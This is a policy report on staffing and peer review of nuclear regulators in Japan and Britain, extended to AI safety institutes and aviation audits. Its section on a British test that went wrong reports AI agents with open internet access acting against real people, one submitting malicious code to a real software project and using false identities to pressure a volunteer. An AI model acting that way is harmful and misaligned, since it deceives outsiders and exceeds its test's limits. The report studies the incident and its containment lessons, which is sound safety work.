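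However, the NRA told the reviewers in a policy discussion that it had replaced retiring researchers mainly with younger people, so its safety research staff had less knowledge and experience overall than before. A recommendation that the NRA develop tools to measure its use of resources also remained open. In 2016 the NRA could not say how many hours it spent on inspecting reactors or on overseeing radioactive sources. Without such figures, a regulator has to guess how many hours each task takes when it works out how many staff it needs.

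### How much of this was the mission's doing

Most of the apparent growth in the regulator's staff after the accident came from reorganization. NISA had about 350 people on nuclear safety in 2007 and the NRA had 920 full-time staff in 2016, but the NRA had absorbed JNES in 2014. NISA, JNES and the commission together already had about 920 people in 2007. The two totals cover somewhat different duties, so the exact match is a coincidence.

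The increases after 2016 have several possible causes besides the mission. The accident had destroyed public trust in the old regulator, and power companies were applying to restart reactors under new safety standards, which created a lot of work. The Nuclear Regulation Authority also began discussing how to solve the problems found in its self-assessment before it received the final mission report. It would probably have hired more people even without the mission.

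The case for an effect is stronger for radiation protection. While the reviewers were in Tokyo, the NRA's commissioners discussed priorities for the coming year and postponed the question of resources for radiation protection until they planned for the year after that. The reviewers objected that the NRA was concentrating on power plants, and recommended giving radiation protection more resources. By 2020 there were seven more radiation inspectors, a government order allowed for 50 in total, and the NRA had its own radiation protection research budget of about 300 million yen a year. The commissioners might have done the same a year later without the review, but the reviewers made their recommendation when the NRA had just postponed the question.

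Both full missions to Japan reported problems with inspection, but the government acted only after the second, in 2016. The review service was much the same, but by then Japan had suffered a nuclear accident and set up a regulator that wanted to change. This suggests that a mission's effect depends heavily on whether the host is already willing to act.

### Britain's three shortages

In Britain, 15 regulators share oversight of nuclear and radiation safety. Eighteen foreign experts and three IAEA staff reviewed them in October 2019 and made 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. The reviewers counted the competence of the regulators' staff among the country's strengths, according to World Nuclear News. Seven experts returned in January 2024. They closed 19 of the recommendations and 10 of the suggestions and made six new findings, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation,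 IAEA mission finds*.

The follow-up team closed all seven of the 2019 recommendations that directly or indirectly concerned the nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), according to ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024). The staffing problems were at smaller units that oversee radiation in hospitals, workplaces and the environment. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) describes what happened at three of them.

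The clearest case in either country of a staffing finding that led to hiring is the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which oversees the medical use of radiation in England. In 2019 it was struggling to inspect every facility regularly, and the reviewers recommended that it seek more inspectors. In response, the CQC analysed its needs, obtained funding, and increased its radiation staff from six to ten, and it had filled every post by August 2023.

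The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees radiation safety at work, received a similar recommendation, and its senior management approved money to increase its specialist radiation inspectors from five to nine. HSE then held six recruitment campaigns but had fewer full-time equivalents afterwards than in 2019. Two of its five specialists were still in training. Nine general inspectors also worked part-time on radiation, each making about ten radiation inspections a year, and HSE had no plans to add more. It was carrying out about as many radiation inspections as before the first mission.

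At the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA), the unit for radioactive substances was 35% understaffed in 2019. By 2024 about a quarter of its posts were vacant, though the same report also gives the shortfall as 10 out of 31 full-time equivalents, nearly a third. The unit had reduced its work to match its staffing. The reviewers noted few improvements and the loss of highly experienced people.

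Pay seems to explain much of the difference. HSE estimated that its salaries were 25% lower than those in industry and at other regulators, mainly ONR. SEPA put the gap with a similar post at England's Environment Agency at around 30%, and said that ONR and industry paid significantly more still. CQC offered competitive salaries and recruited during the same period, after the same mission. Three regulators are too few to prove this, but HSE already had the money for four more specialists and could not fill the posts.

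Neither HSE nor SEPA could solve this alone, because changes to their pay needed government approval. HSE began reviewing its pay in 2021. Ministers in its parent department approved the resulting proposal in December 2023, but another minister had yet to decide on it when the follow-up mission opened. The reviewers called pay reform "essential" and recommended that the UK and Scottish governments make competitive salaries possible for expert posts. However, higher pay at HSE might draw some specialists away from other regulators.

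Hiring outside experts was an alternative, but both regulators had objections. HSE believed that consultants would not meet the IAEA's expectations for high-hazard work, though the reviewers suggested that it reconsider. SEPA used them for one-off projects but not for its core duties, because it feared that its own staff would leave to become better-paid consultants.

### What "closed" means

In the table, "closed on confidence" marks findings that a follow-up team closed before the work was complete, because it trusted the host to finish.

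| Regulator | What reviewers recommended | What had changed by the follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRA, Japan | More resources for radiation protection | 19 radiation inspectors instead of 12 | Closed on confidence |
| NRA, Japan | Better training, evaluation of competence and research links | Longer inspector training, oral examinations, joint research | Closed on confidence |
| CQC, Britain | Seek more inspectors and match resources to risk | Ten staff instead of six, and an inspection strategy | Closed |
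| HSE, Britain | More inspectors of two kinds | Fewer full-time equivalents | Open |
| SEPA, Britain | A competence framework, a human resources plan and a training plan | A framework and a directory of courses, but no human resources plan | Closed on confidence |

The results depend partly on how the reviewers worded their recommendations. They had told HSE to increase its number of inspectors, so it could meet the recommendation only by adding inspectors. They had asked SEPA for a framework and plans, most of which it could produce with a quarter of its posts empty. The human resources plan was still missing, but the team closed the finding because SEPA was developing one. The team addressed the staff shortage in a new recommendation to the Scottish Government.

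Reviewers have a practical reason to close a finding before the regulator has hired anyone. In the two to four years before a follow-up, the government has to approve new posts and the regulator has to recruit and train people. Training a Japanese inspector takes two years. If reviewers insisted on seeing fully trained staff, they would have to leave most staffing findings open, even at regulators doing everything they could. But once a finding is closed on confidence, outsiders might not check it until the next full mission, which in Japan came six years after the follow-up.

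The headline numbers don't show these distinctions. Britain's 19 closed recommendations are 79% of the total. Its first eight recommendations cover the government, international cooperation and the regulators' main responsibilities, and include all three on staffing. The follow-up team closed seven of these eight, but only three were complete. It closed another three on confidence. The other closed recommendation had asked for two changes to the law, of which the government had made only one, and the team turned the second change into a new recommendation. Of Japan's first five recommendations, the team closed three on confidence and left two open. The US record of 19 suggestions closed out of 20 may include similar differences.

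A government can also carry out a recommendation without solving the underlying problem. In 2019 reviewers asked Britain to publish a single statement of its safety policy. It published one in 2021, including an assurance that the legal framework gave all regulators "sufficient financial and human resources". The follow-up team closed the recommendation because the document existed. But the team also learned that some regulators had cut back their oversight because of vacancies, and that the government had given regulators extra duties without extra money, so it made a new recommendation that the governments provide adequate resources.

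Closure thus measures whether a host has acted on what the reviewers wrote. The numbers of trained staff in post, vacancies and completed inspections are better measures of whether staffing has improved.

### Objections to peer review, and some replies

A host has a lot of control over what reviewers see. In 2007 Japan limited the review to power plants and left out radiation protection. Britain hosted three narrower missions before its first full-scope one in 2019. But hosts sometimes choose to widen the scope. Japan asked the 2020 team to add the transport of radioactive material, which the 2016 mission had not covered, and received four recommendations and a suggestion on it. The willingness of some hosts to widen a review is of little help with a government that does not want one at all.

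Reviewers also have reasons to go easy on colleagues. Bruce Mallett of the United States was on the team that reviewed Japan in 2007. Kunihisa Soda, a member of the commission that checked NISA's work, took part in the meetings on the Japanese side. Three years later, Soda was deputy leader of the team that reviewed the US regulator. Nothing suggests that either of them held back, but an auditor with such ties to a client would normally have to declare them. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people outside nuclear regulators know enough about the work to judge it. Mixed teams help, since a reviewer who wants to spare a colleague still has to persuade experts from several other countries.

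The language can be so polite that readers miss the criticism. In 2007 the reviewers wrote that NISA seemed to "direct and overrule" the companies instead of listening to them, but the corresponding suggestion was that NISA "continue to foster" frank and open relations with industry. A minister who read only the list of findings would have missed the problem. The IAEA would presumably reply that missions are meant for mutual learning, and that regulators speak more openly to visitors who are not trying to embarrass them. Reviewers can also be blunt, as in 2024, when they wrote of the "extreme challenges" HSE faced in recruiting people and told the government that low pay was largely to blame.

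Publication is voluntary too, so the public record may be too favourable. In 2019, publication depended on the agreement of British ministers, which they gave. The UK government has also published its response to the 2024 findings. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority received its latest mission report on 6 May 2026 and had posted it by 13 May. Public reports let journalists and legislators check a government's own account of a mission, which tends to quote the praise. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA, Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna said the latest mission had observed a "highly independent regulator with clear leadership", and mentioned its recommendations only in general terms.

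The most serious objection is that no government has to pay for what reviewers recommend. Japan could ignore the 2007 criticism of its inspections, and HSE was still waiting for its pay reform more than four years after the first British mission. A mission can still help a regulator argue for money. CQC obtained funding for four more posts after the reviewers' finding, and the NRA announced its hiring plans within days of receiving its report. The 2024 team called HSE's pay reform essential, which gave HSE an outside opinion to put to the minister who still had to decide. A finding helps most when it names the body that controls the money, as the new British recommendations do. If it only tells a regulator to recruit more people, the finance ministry can treat the shortage as the regulator's own failure.

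Much of the benefit may come before the reviewers arrive. The NRA found its staff shortage in its self-assessment and started work on it early, so the reviewers mainly confirmed what it already knew. A country could in principle assess itself without inviting anyone, but a visit sets a deadline, and managers are less likely to leave out an awkward fact if foreign experts may discover it two months later. The reviewers also found problems that the hosts had missed or put off addressing, such as the NRA's neglect of radiation protection.

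### How to measure the effect

Follow-up missions are the closest thing to an official evaluation in these two countries. They are a reasonable way to find out what a host has done, but they cannot show whether it would have done the same without the original mission, because there is no comparison with an unreviewed regulator.

Follow-up teams are not fully independent of the original missions. Ramzi Jammal of Canada led both missions to Britain, and Carl-Magnus Larsson of Australia was deputy leader of both the 2016 and 2020 missions to Japan. They knew the countries well, which saves time, but they were also judging the response to their own teams' advice.

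A better evaluation would collect staffing figures for several years before and after each mission and compare regulators that received a staffing finding with similar ones that did not. It would count trained people in post and inspections completed, and adjust for new duties and for mergers like that of JNES with the NRA. Hosts choose when to invite a mission, often when they are already planning reforms, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the mission's effect. Evaluators could partly correct for this by separating problems the host had already promised to fix in its self-assessment from those the reviewers raised first. If staffing improved as much for both kinds, that would suggest the mission itself had an effect.

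## What expertise AI institutes have and who checks it now

No international body sends reviewers to AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems or study their safety. These institutes are much younger than nuclear regulators. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

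Most AI institutes resemble a nuclear technical support organization more than a regulator. They employ specialists who can analyse a risk, but they do not license AI models, and most cannot punish a company that ignores their advice. A nuclear regulator mainly checks a safety case written by the company, while an AI institute usually tests the model itself, often before release. The institute tells the developer what it found, and in most countries the developer decides how to respond.

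### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, with experience from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director came from GCHQ, a British intelligence agency.

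Such backgrounds, like engineering degrees at a nuclear regulator, are only indirect evidence of competence, because the work calls for unusual combinations of skills. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. Someone who is good at manipulating chatbots may get an answer, but it takes a biologist to tell whether the answer is dangerous or only sounds convincing. The number of technical staff does not show whether the institute has enough people with each skill.

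Some of the staff used to work for the companies whose models they now test. This is hard to avoid in a small field, as nuclear regulators have found. A reviewer who applied the IAEA's staffing guide would ask whether the institute keeps recruits away from their former employers' models, and whether any recruits still own shares in those companies.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. The British institute still pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider it good at attracting technical talent. The Health and Safety Executive's unfilled posts suggest this may not last.

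The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. The institute's testers were no less competent during those 17 days, but they could not test the newest models. The IAEA, by contrast, requires that nuclear inspectors have free access to a plant at any time.

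The institute does not appear to want a regulator's powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to help develop good practice that could later become formal standards.

The American institute, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. It too has relied on companies to share information voluntarily. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director.

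The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. This hinders outsiders more than the small budget does, because it leaves them little of the centre's recent work to judge. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress its findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

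The centre's legal basis is weak as well. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

A small institute can use outside expertise, as small nuclear regulators do. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test should help government agencies judge those risks. To be an intelligent customer, the centre needs someone who knows enough chemistry to say whether a high score on the test means real danger. It also needs to consider Scale's business interests, since Meta, which develops AI models, bought a large stake in the company in 2025.

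### The EU's staffing law

The EU has gone furthest in giving public bodies legal powers over AI. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and impose fines, but developers do not need a licence from the office before releasing a model.

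National authorities oversee most other AI products. Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority, which polices products in use, and one notifying authority, which approves the organizations that certify products. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act*, the market surveillance authorities can examine a company's documents, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties. These powers are much closer to a nuclear regulator's than the British institute's are.

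Article 70 of the Act sets staffing rules for these national authorities. It is the closest existing law to Requirement 18, the IAEA's staffing rule for nuclear regulators. Paragraph 3, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires each authority to have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available". Their expertise has to include seven fields:

- AI technologies, which they must understand in depth
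- data and data computing
- the protection of personal data
- cybersecurity
- fundamental rights
- risks to health and safety
- existing standards and legal requirements

The paragraph does not state whether each expert must know all seven fields or whether the staff can cover them together. Only collective coverage is realistic, since hardly anyone is an expert on both source code and fundamental rights.

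All seven fields fall into two of the four groups in the IAEA's quadrant model, the legal basis and the technical disciplines. The list omits the other two groups, which are regulatory practices, such as how to inspect a company or choose a penalty, and personal behaviour, such as a willingness to keep questioning a vague answer. An authority could therefore satisfy the list with specialists who had never carried out an inspection.

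| | Nuclear regulators | National AI authorities under Article 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | "Sufficient", in proportion to what the regulator oversees | "Sufficient" and permanently available |
| Competences | Each regulator works out its own list | The law names seven fields |
| Review of needs | Periodically and after substantial changes | Every year |
| Reports on resources | To the other parties to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, every three years | To the European Commission, every two years |
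| Visits by foreign experts | If the government invites an IRRS mission | None |

Article 70 is in some respects stricter than the IAEA's requirements. Unlike them, it is binding law throughout the EU. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 70* as of May 2026, each member state must also report on its authorities' funding and staff and assess whether they are adequate. The first reports were due by 2 August 2025, and the next are due by 2 August 2027. The Commission passes these reports to the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, for discussion and possible recommendations.

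This is peer review conducted entirely on paper, much like the review meetings of the nuclear convention. The member state judges its own authorities and can define "adequate" as what it already funds. The paragraph on reporting does not require anyone to publish the reports.

Many states were not ready to give a meaningful report by the first deadline, which was also the deadline for naming their authorities. A government can hardly say whether an authority has enough staff before it has chosen the authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The list is an imperfect measure, because a state may have chosen an authority without completing the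 paperwork.

Article 70 also does not require the AI Office, which enforces the rules for the most capable models, to report on its staffing, because the article covers only national authorities.

### The international network and its joint tests

Institutes from several countries have worked together since November 2024, originally as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a narrower focus on how to measure what AI systems do, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions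 in AI evaluations*.

The main practical work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has been a series of joint tests. In a pilot in November 2024, members examined how differences in method affected the results for a single model. They documented how they had run their tests so that they could compare approaches. They also tested the model with two programs, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to see how well such tools could work together.

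Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The network presented it in Paris in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Wide membership is useful here because a team that works only in English may not notice that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Korean.

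In July 2025 the network published the results of a third exercise, on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The AI Security Institute lists the same nine participants as in the language exercise, and the United States is not among them.

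The leading role of Japan and Singapore is some evidence of their expertise. Their headcounts would be harder to interpret, because in 2024 Japan placed its institute inside a government technology agency and Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. A researcher at that centre who spends one day a week testing models might or might not count as staff. Comparisons of nuclear regulators have the same difficulty.

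When teams get different results in a joint test, the difference alone does not show who made a mistake, because nobody knows the correct figure in advance. Suppose one team finds that an agent completes 30% of a set of tasks and another finds that it completes 45%. The lower figure might come from a programming mistake, but the teams might also have allowed the agent different numbers of attempts or given it different tools, and both could be competent.

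Two institutes can still learn a lot by testing the same model separately. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the American and British institutes were then known, ran independent tests as part of a joint evaluation covering biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. They shared their initial findings, so each had a chance to notice any important ability the other had missed.

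The network has also begun to write down good practice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers topics such as setting the aims of a test and choosing suitable tests. Members continued this work at a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

None of these activities is a review of the institutes themselves. In a joint exercise, participants test AI models and compare methods, but no one checks whether a participant has enough competent staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, or whether it runs its own tests safely.

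### A British test that went wrong

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well AI agents can hack. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents acted against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

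The problem occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that involved Mythos 5, so it occurred in roughly a fifth of that model's runs.

The institute gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to finish within the intended limits. The institute accepts that these choices partly enabled the behaviour, but they do not fully explain it, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

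The institute had no monitoring designed to watch this test live. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The behaviour had started on 25 July, so the agents could act against outsiders over several days before anyone noticed.

The staff clearly had technical skill. They traced the cause quickly, reviewed every run and published an unflattering account. But the institute failed to manage the risk of its own test. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, less capable models and, by its own account, did not reconsider this quickly enough. An assessor who looked only at the staff's qualifications would have missed this failure, much as the 2007 mission to Japan underestimated the regulator's complacency.

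*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some critics thought the danger should have been obvious, particularly after a similar incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A visitor from another institute might not have objected, though. The British institute describes its settings as common practice, and people who work in the same way tend to have the same blind spots. But it also reports that it already used tighter internet controls in all its other evaluations, and its guidelines recommended adapting containment to each test. A careful visitor could have asked why this test was the exception.

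The institute concluded that it and other testers should grant internet access only when they can justify it, monitor tests live so that they can block actions outside the intended limits, and design each test on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed those limits. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had made the changes. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by 1 October it could resume most of its testing. Three weeks later, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it stated a stricter principle, that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

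Testers also have to interpret bad behaviour correctly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. They advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. A tester who dismissed such behaviour as play-acting could miss the next serious problem.

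Most of the people who have examined the incident so far had a stake in it. The institute investigated itself, and Anthropic analysed the behaviour of its own model. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped strengthen the institute's security, is another part of the British government. The institute published some of the instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders could form their own view. OpenAI and Anthropic had not done so after their own incidents.

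In August the institute also announced plans for an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The two were still working out its scope. The review could establish why nobody was watching the test as it ran, but an investigation of a single incident would not normally examine whether the institute employs enough biologists.

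## Whether AI institutes could be peer reviewed internationally

An IRRS mission relies on conditions that the nuclear field took decades to create. Most of these conditions do not yet hold for AI institutes, which are much younger.

| What a mission relies on | Nuclear regulators | AI institutes today |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | The IAEA's requirements and guides | Fails, but a few institutes could agree on a short list |
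| Qualified peers from outside the host | Regulators in many countries | Enough for a small team, too few for a regular programme |
| A trusted secretariat | The IAEA | Fails, though a temporary one is possible |
| Access to confidential work | Broad, with nuclear security optional | Fails for unreleased models, possible for finished tests |
| Willing hosts | 149 missions from 2006 to 2024 | Holds for a few countries at most |
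| Methods that stay valid between reviews | Mostly, since reactors change slowly | Fails |

### Standards and reviewers

IRRS reviewers must cite an IAEA standard for each recommendation, but AI institutes have no equivalent standards. Article 70 of the EU's AI Act comes closest, but it covers only national authorities in the EU. The institutes' network has published advice on running automated tests, but the advice does not cover how many people an institute needs or what they should know.

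The gap in standards is easier to close than it looks, because the IAEA's rules on staffing are general. The requirement for "a sufficient number of qualified and competent staff" would suit an AI institute without change, as would the requirements for a staffing plan, a strategy for replacing people who leave, and training based on an analysis of needs. A few institutes could adopt these at a single meeting, but they would find it much harder to agree on technical rules, such as how many attempts to give an AI agent at each task. Reviewers could instead ask whether the institute had good reasons for the number it chose.

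Accreditation is another option. Accreditation bodies check the organizations that issue certificates or run tests, and international networks let countries accept one another's results. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out that these networks still have to be extended to AI. An AI institute is in some ways a testing laboratory, so accreditation fits, but the assessors would also lack settled methods to check against.

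Finding reviewers for AI institutes would be difficult. The IAEA's IRRS teams usually have 12 to 21 members, none of them from the host country. If 11 countries have AI institutes, a team of 12 would need, on average, more than one expert from each of the other ten. A small institute could lose its only biologist for two weeks. A team of five is more realistic.

Private auditors might eventually enlarge the pool. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists several new American laws and bills. California passed a law in September 2026 that creates a register of AI auditors, who have until 2029 to register. Connecticut will try out up to five approved organizations that assess the risks of AI systems. Under a federal discussion draft of June 2026, the American institute would license organizations to audit the most capable AI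 models twice a year. The institute would then assess the auditors' competence without any outside review of its own.

Auditors who earn their living from AI developers would have a conflict of interest, and a review team would have to check for it. But some reviewers could come from outside AI. A nuclear inspector, or someone who runs a laboratory for dangerous viruses, knows how an organization should approve hazardous work and who should be able to stop it. They are also less likely to share the testers' habits.

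### The secretariat and the secrets

An international peer review needs someone to choose the reviewers, settle disputes over scope, and make sure the host doesn't edit out the criticism. The IAEA has permanent staff for this. Britain coordinates the AI institutes' network, so if it organized a review of its own institute, it would be choosing its own examiners. An official on loan from another member could run a single review, but a permanent programme would need a body that governments trust even when its findings are unwelcome.

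Building one could take a long time. Historian Elisabeth Roehrlich notes in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create after the Second World War, and that governments were competing for leadership as well as trying to manage risks. Existing secretariats can also weaken. The World Health Organization (WHO), which assesses medicines regulators, says its restructuring from June to December 2025 disrupted planning and funding in the department that does this work.

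Confidentiality is a harder problem. An AI institute often sees a model before release, under an agreement with the developer, and its results may include instructions that would help someone make a weapon. Some institutes also work with intelligence agencies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because rules in those areas are often unpublished, and a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist. A foreign reviewer would have the same difficulty telling whether an institute had done work in secret or had not done it.

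Much of what reviewers need is less sensitive. They can read a staffing plan, training records and declarations of financial interests without learning anything about an unreleased model. They can also study a finished test with the dangerous details removed, or watch the staff test an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A review limited to this evidence would leave out the institute's most sensitive tests, where mistakes may matter most.

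Few AI institutes are likely to volunteer for international review. The British institute is a plausible host because it has been open about its own incident. The American centre no longer publishes its research. A review that put the centre's needs on record might help its staff, but the White House is unlikely to invite foreigners to publish one.

### A competence map for one task

The following map, which is entirely illustrative, applies the IAEA's SARCoN method to an imaginary AI institute that has ten days with a new frontier model before its release. The institute has to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. B stands for basic, M for medium and H for high.

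| Quadrant | Competence | Needed two years ago, for a chatbot | Needed now, for an agent | Highest level on the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal basis | The agreement with the developer, secrecy and computer misuse law | B | M | M |
| 2. Technical disciplines | Getting a model to show its full abilities | M | H | H |
| 2. Technical disciplines | Hacking | M | H | H |
| 2. Technical disciplines | Biology, including laboratory practice | H | H | **M** |
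| 2. Technical disciplines | Statistics | M | M | M |
| 3. Practices | Containing and monitoring a dangerous test | B | H | **B** |
| 3. Practices | Deciding when the evidence is good enough to report | M | M | M |
| 4. Personal behaviour | Explaining results to ministers and developers | M | M | M |
| 4. Personal behaviour | Willingness to question colleagues and former employers | H | H | H |

The third quadrant needs the most adaptation because the IAEA's version covers tasks such as licensing and enforcement, which most AI institutes do not do. The version for AI institutes covers the practical side of testing instead.

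The team has long had a gap in biology. Its biologist can follow a model's advice on growing a virus but can't always tell whether the advice would work in a laboratory. The institute could hire an outside virologist for the test, and its own biologist knows enough to write the brief and judge the virologist's answer.

The gap in containment is new. Two years ago the model could only produce text, so basic precautions were enough. An agent with internet access can act against real people while the testers are asleep, so the required level has risen by two steps. Nobody has left the team or become worse at the job, but the staff's competence has not risen to match. A similar gap seems to have opened at the British institute before its July incident.

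Containment should come first, because a mistake there could harm people outside the institute. The institute could run the test on a network with no internet connection until it can borrow a security engineer from another agency. It would learn less about what the model can do that way, but ten days is too short to train anyone.

The levels themselves are debatable. Ibero-American regulators could draw on decades of experience when they decided what a site inspector needs to know, while an AI institute's managers may have two or three years. Two institutes could easily test their managers' judgement by filling in the "needed now" column separately and comparing the results. If one wrote "high" for containment and the other wrote "basic", it would be worth resolving the disagreement before either ran its next test.

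### Whether three years is too long

SARCoN's trainers advise repeating the assessment every three years. In the example, a two-level gap in containment opened in two years, so an institute on a three-year cycle could have run dangerous tests for a year or more before its next assessment.

The IRRS timetable would be slower still, because governments usually request a mission two or three years ahead. An AI institute that requested one now, in December 2026, would host it in late 2028 or 2029. The British institute is only three years old, so by then it could have mostly different staff and be testing very different systems.

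An institute's legal status, funding, staffing plan and handling of conflicts of interest change slowly enough for a review every three years. Its test methods need checking at least once a year, and again whenever it starts testing a kind of system that is new to it. The IAEA's staffing guide similarly recommends that nuclear regulators reassess their competence needs after substantial changes.

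Annual visits would require many reviewers. If teams of five visited 11 institutes every year, the institutes would have to supply 55 reviewers a year. Written checks could replace most of these visits. Reviewers could also concentrate on how an institute updates its methods, since those findings should stay relevant longer than comments on a particular test. They might ask who has to reapprove the settings when a more capable model arrives, and whether that person has ever refused.

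### Aviation audits

Other fields review national regulators more strictly than the IAEA does. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee aviation safety and gives each a score. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, auditors work through a standard set of questions, 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. They mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The score is simple:

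**score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

A state that satisfied 500 out of 790 applicable questions would score 63%. ICAO also calculates the score separately for eight parts of the oversight system, one of which is qualified technical personnel. To score well on that part, a state has to set minimum qualifications, train staff initially and at intervals, and keep training records. A different part covers staffing levels and funding. ICAO recommends that states use a method to calculate how many people they need, and that they offer pay and conditions good enough to recruit and keep them.

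The world averages below come from 159 states.

| Part of the oversight system | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Authorities, their staffing and funding | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical personnel | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
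| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance of the industry | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

The score for technical personnel rose more than any other but is still one of the lowest. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because industry pays more. In July 2026, ICAO put the overall world average for 2025 at 69% and again listed the shortage of qualified technical staff among the main weaknesses.

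ICAO's scores let it show where the world's regulators are weak, which the IAEA's separate mission reports do not. ICAO is also stricter about closing findings. A state has to resolve every deficiency in a finding and ICAO has to verify the evidence, whereas the IAEA can close a finding if it is confident that the state will finish the work.

But the table also shows that states improved much more on regulations, staff and guidance than on surveillance and resolving problems, which is the work the staff are there to do. Better-trained inspectors may take years to improve surveillance, or some states may have learned to produce the training programmes and records that auditors ask for. A score for staff qualifications doesn't measure whether inspectors notice a badly maintained engine.

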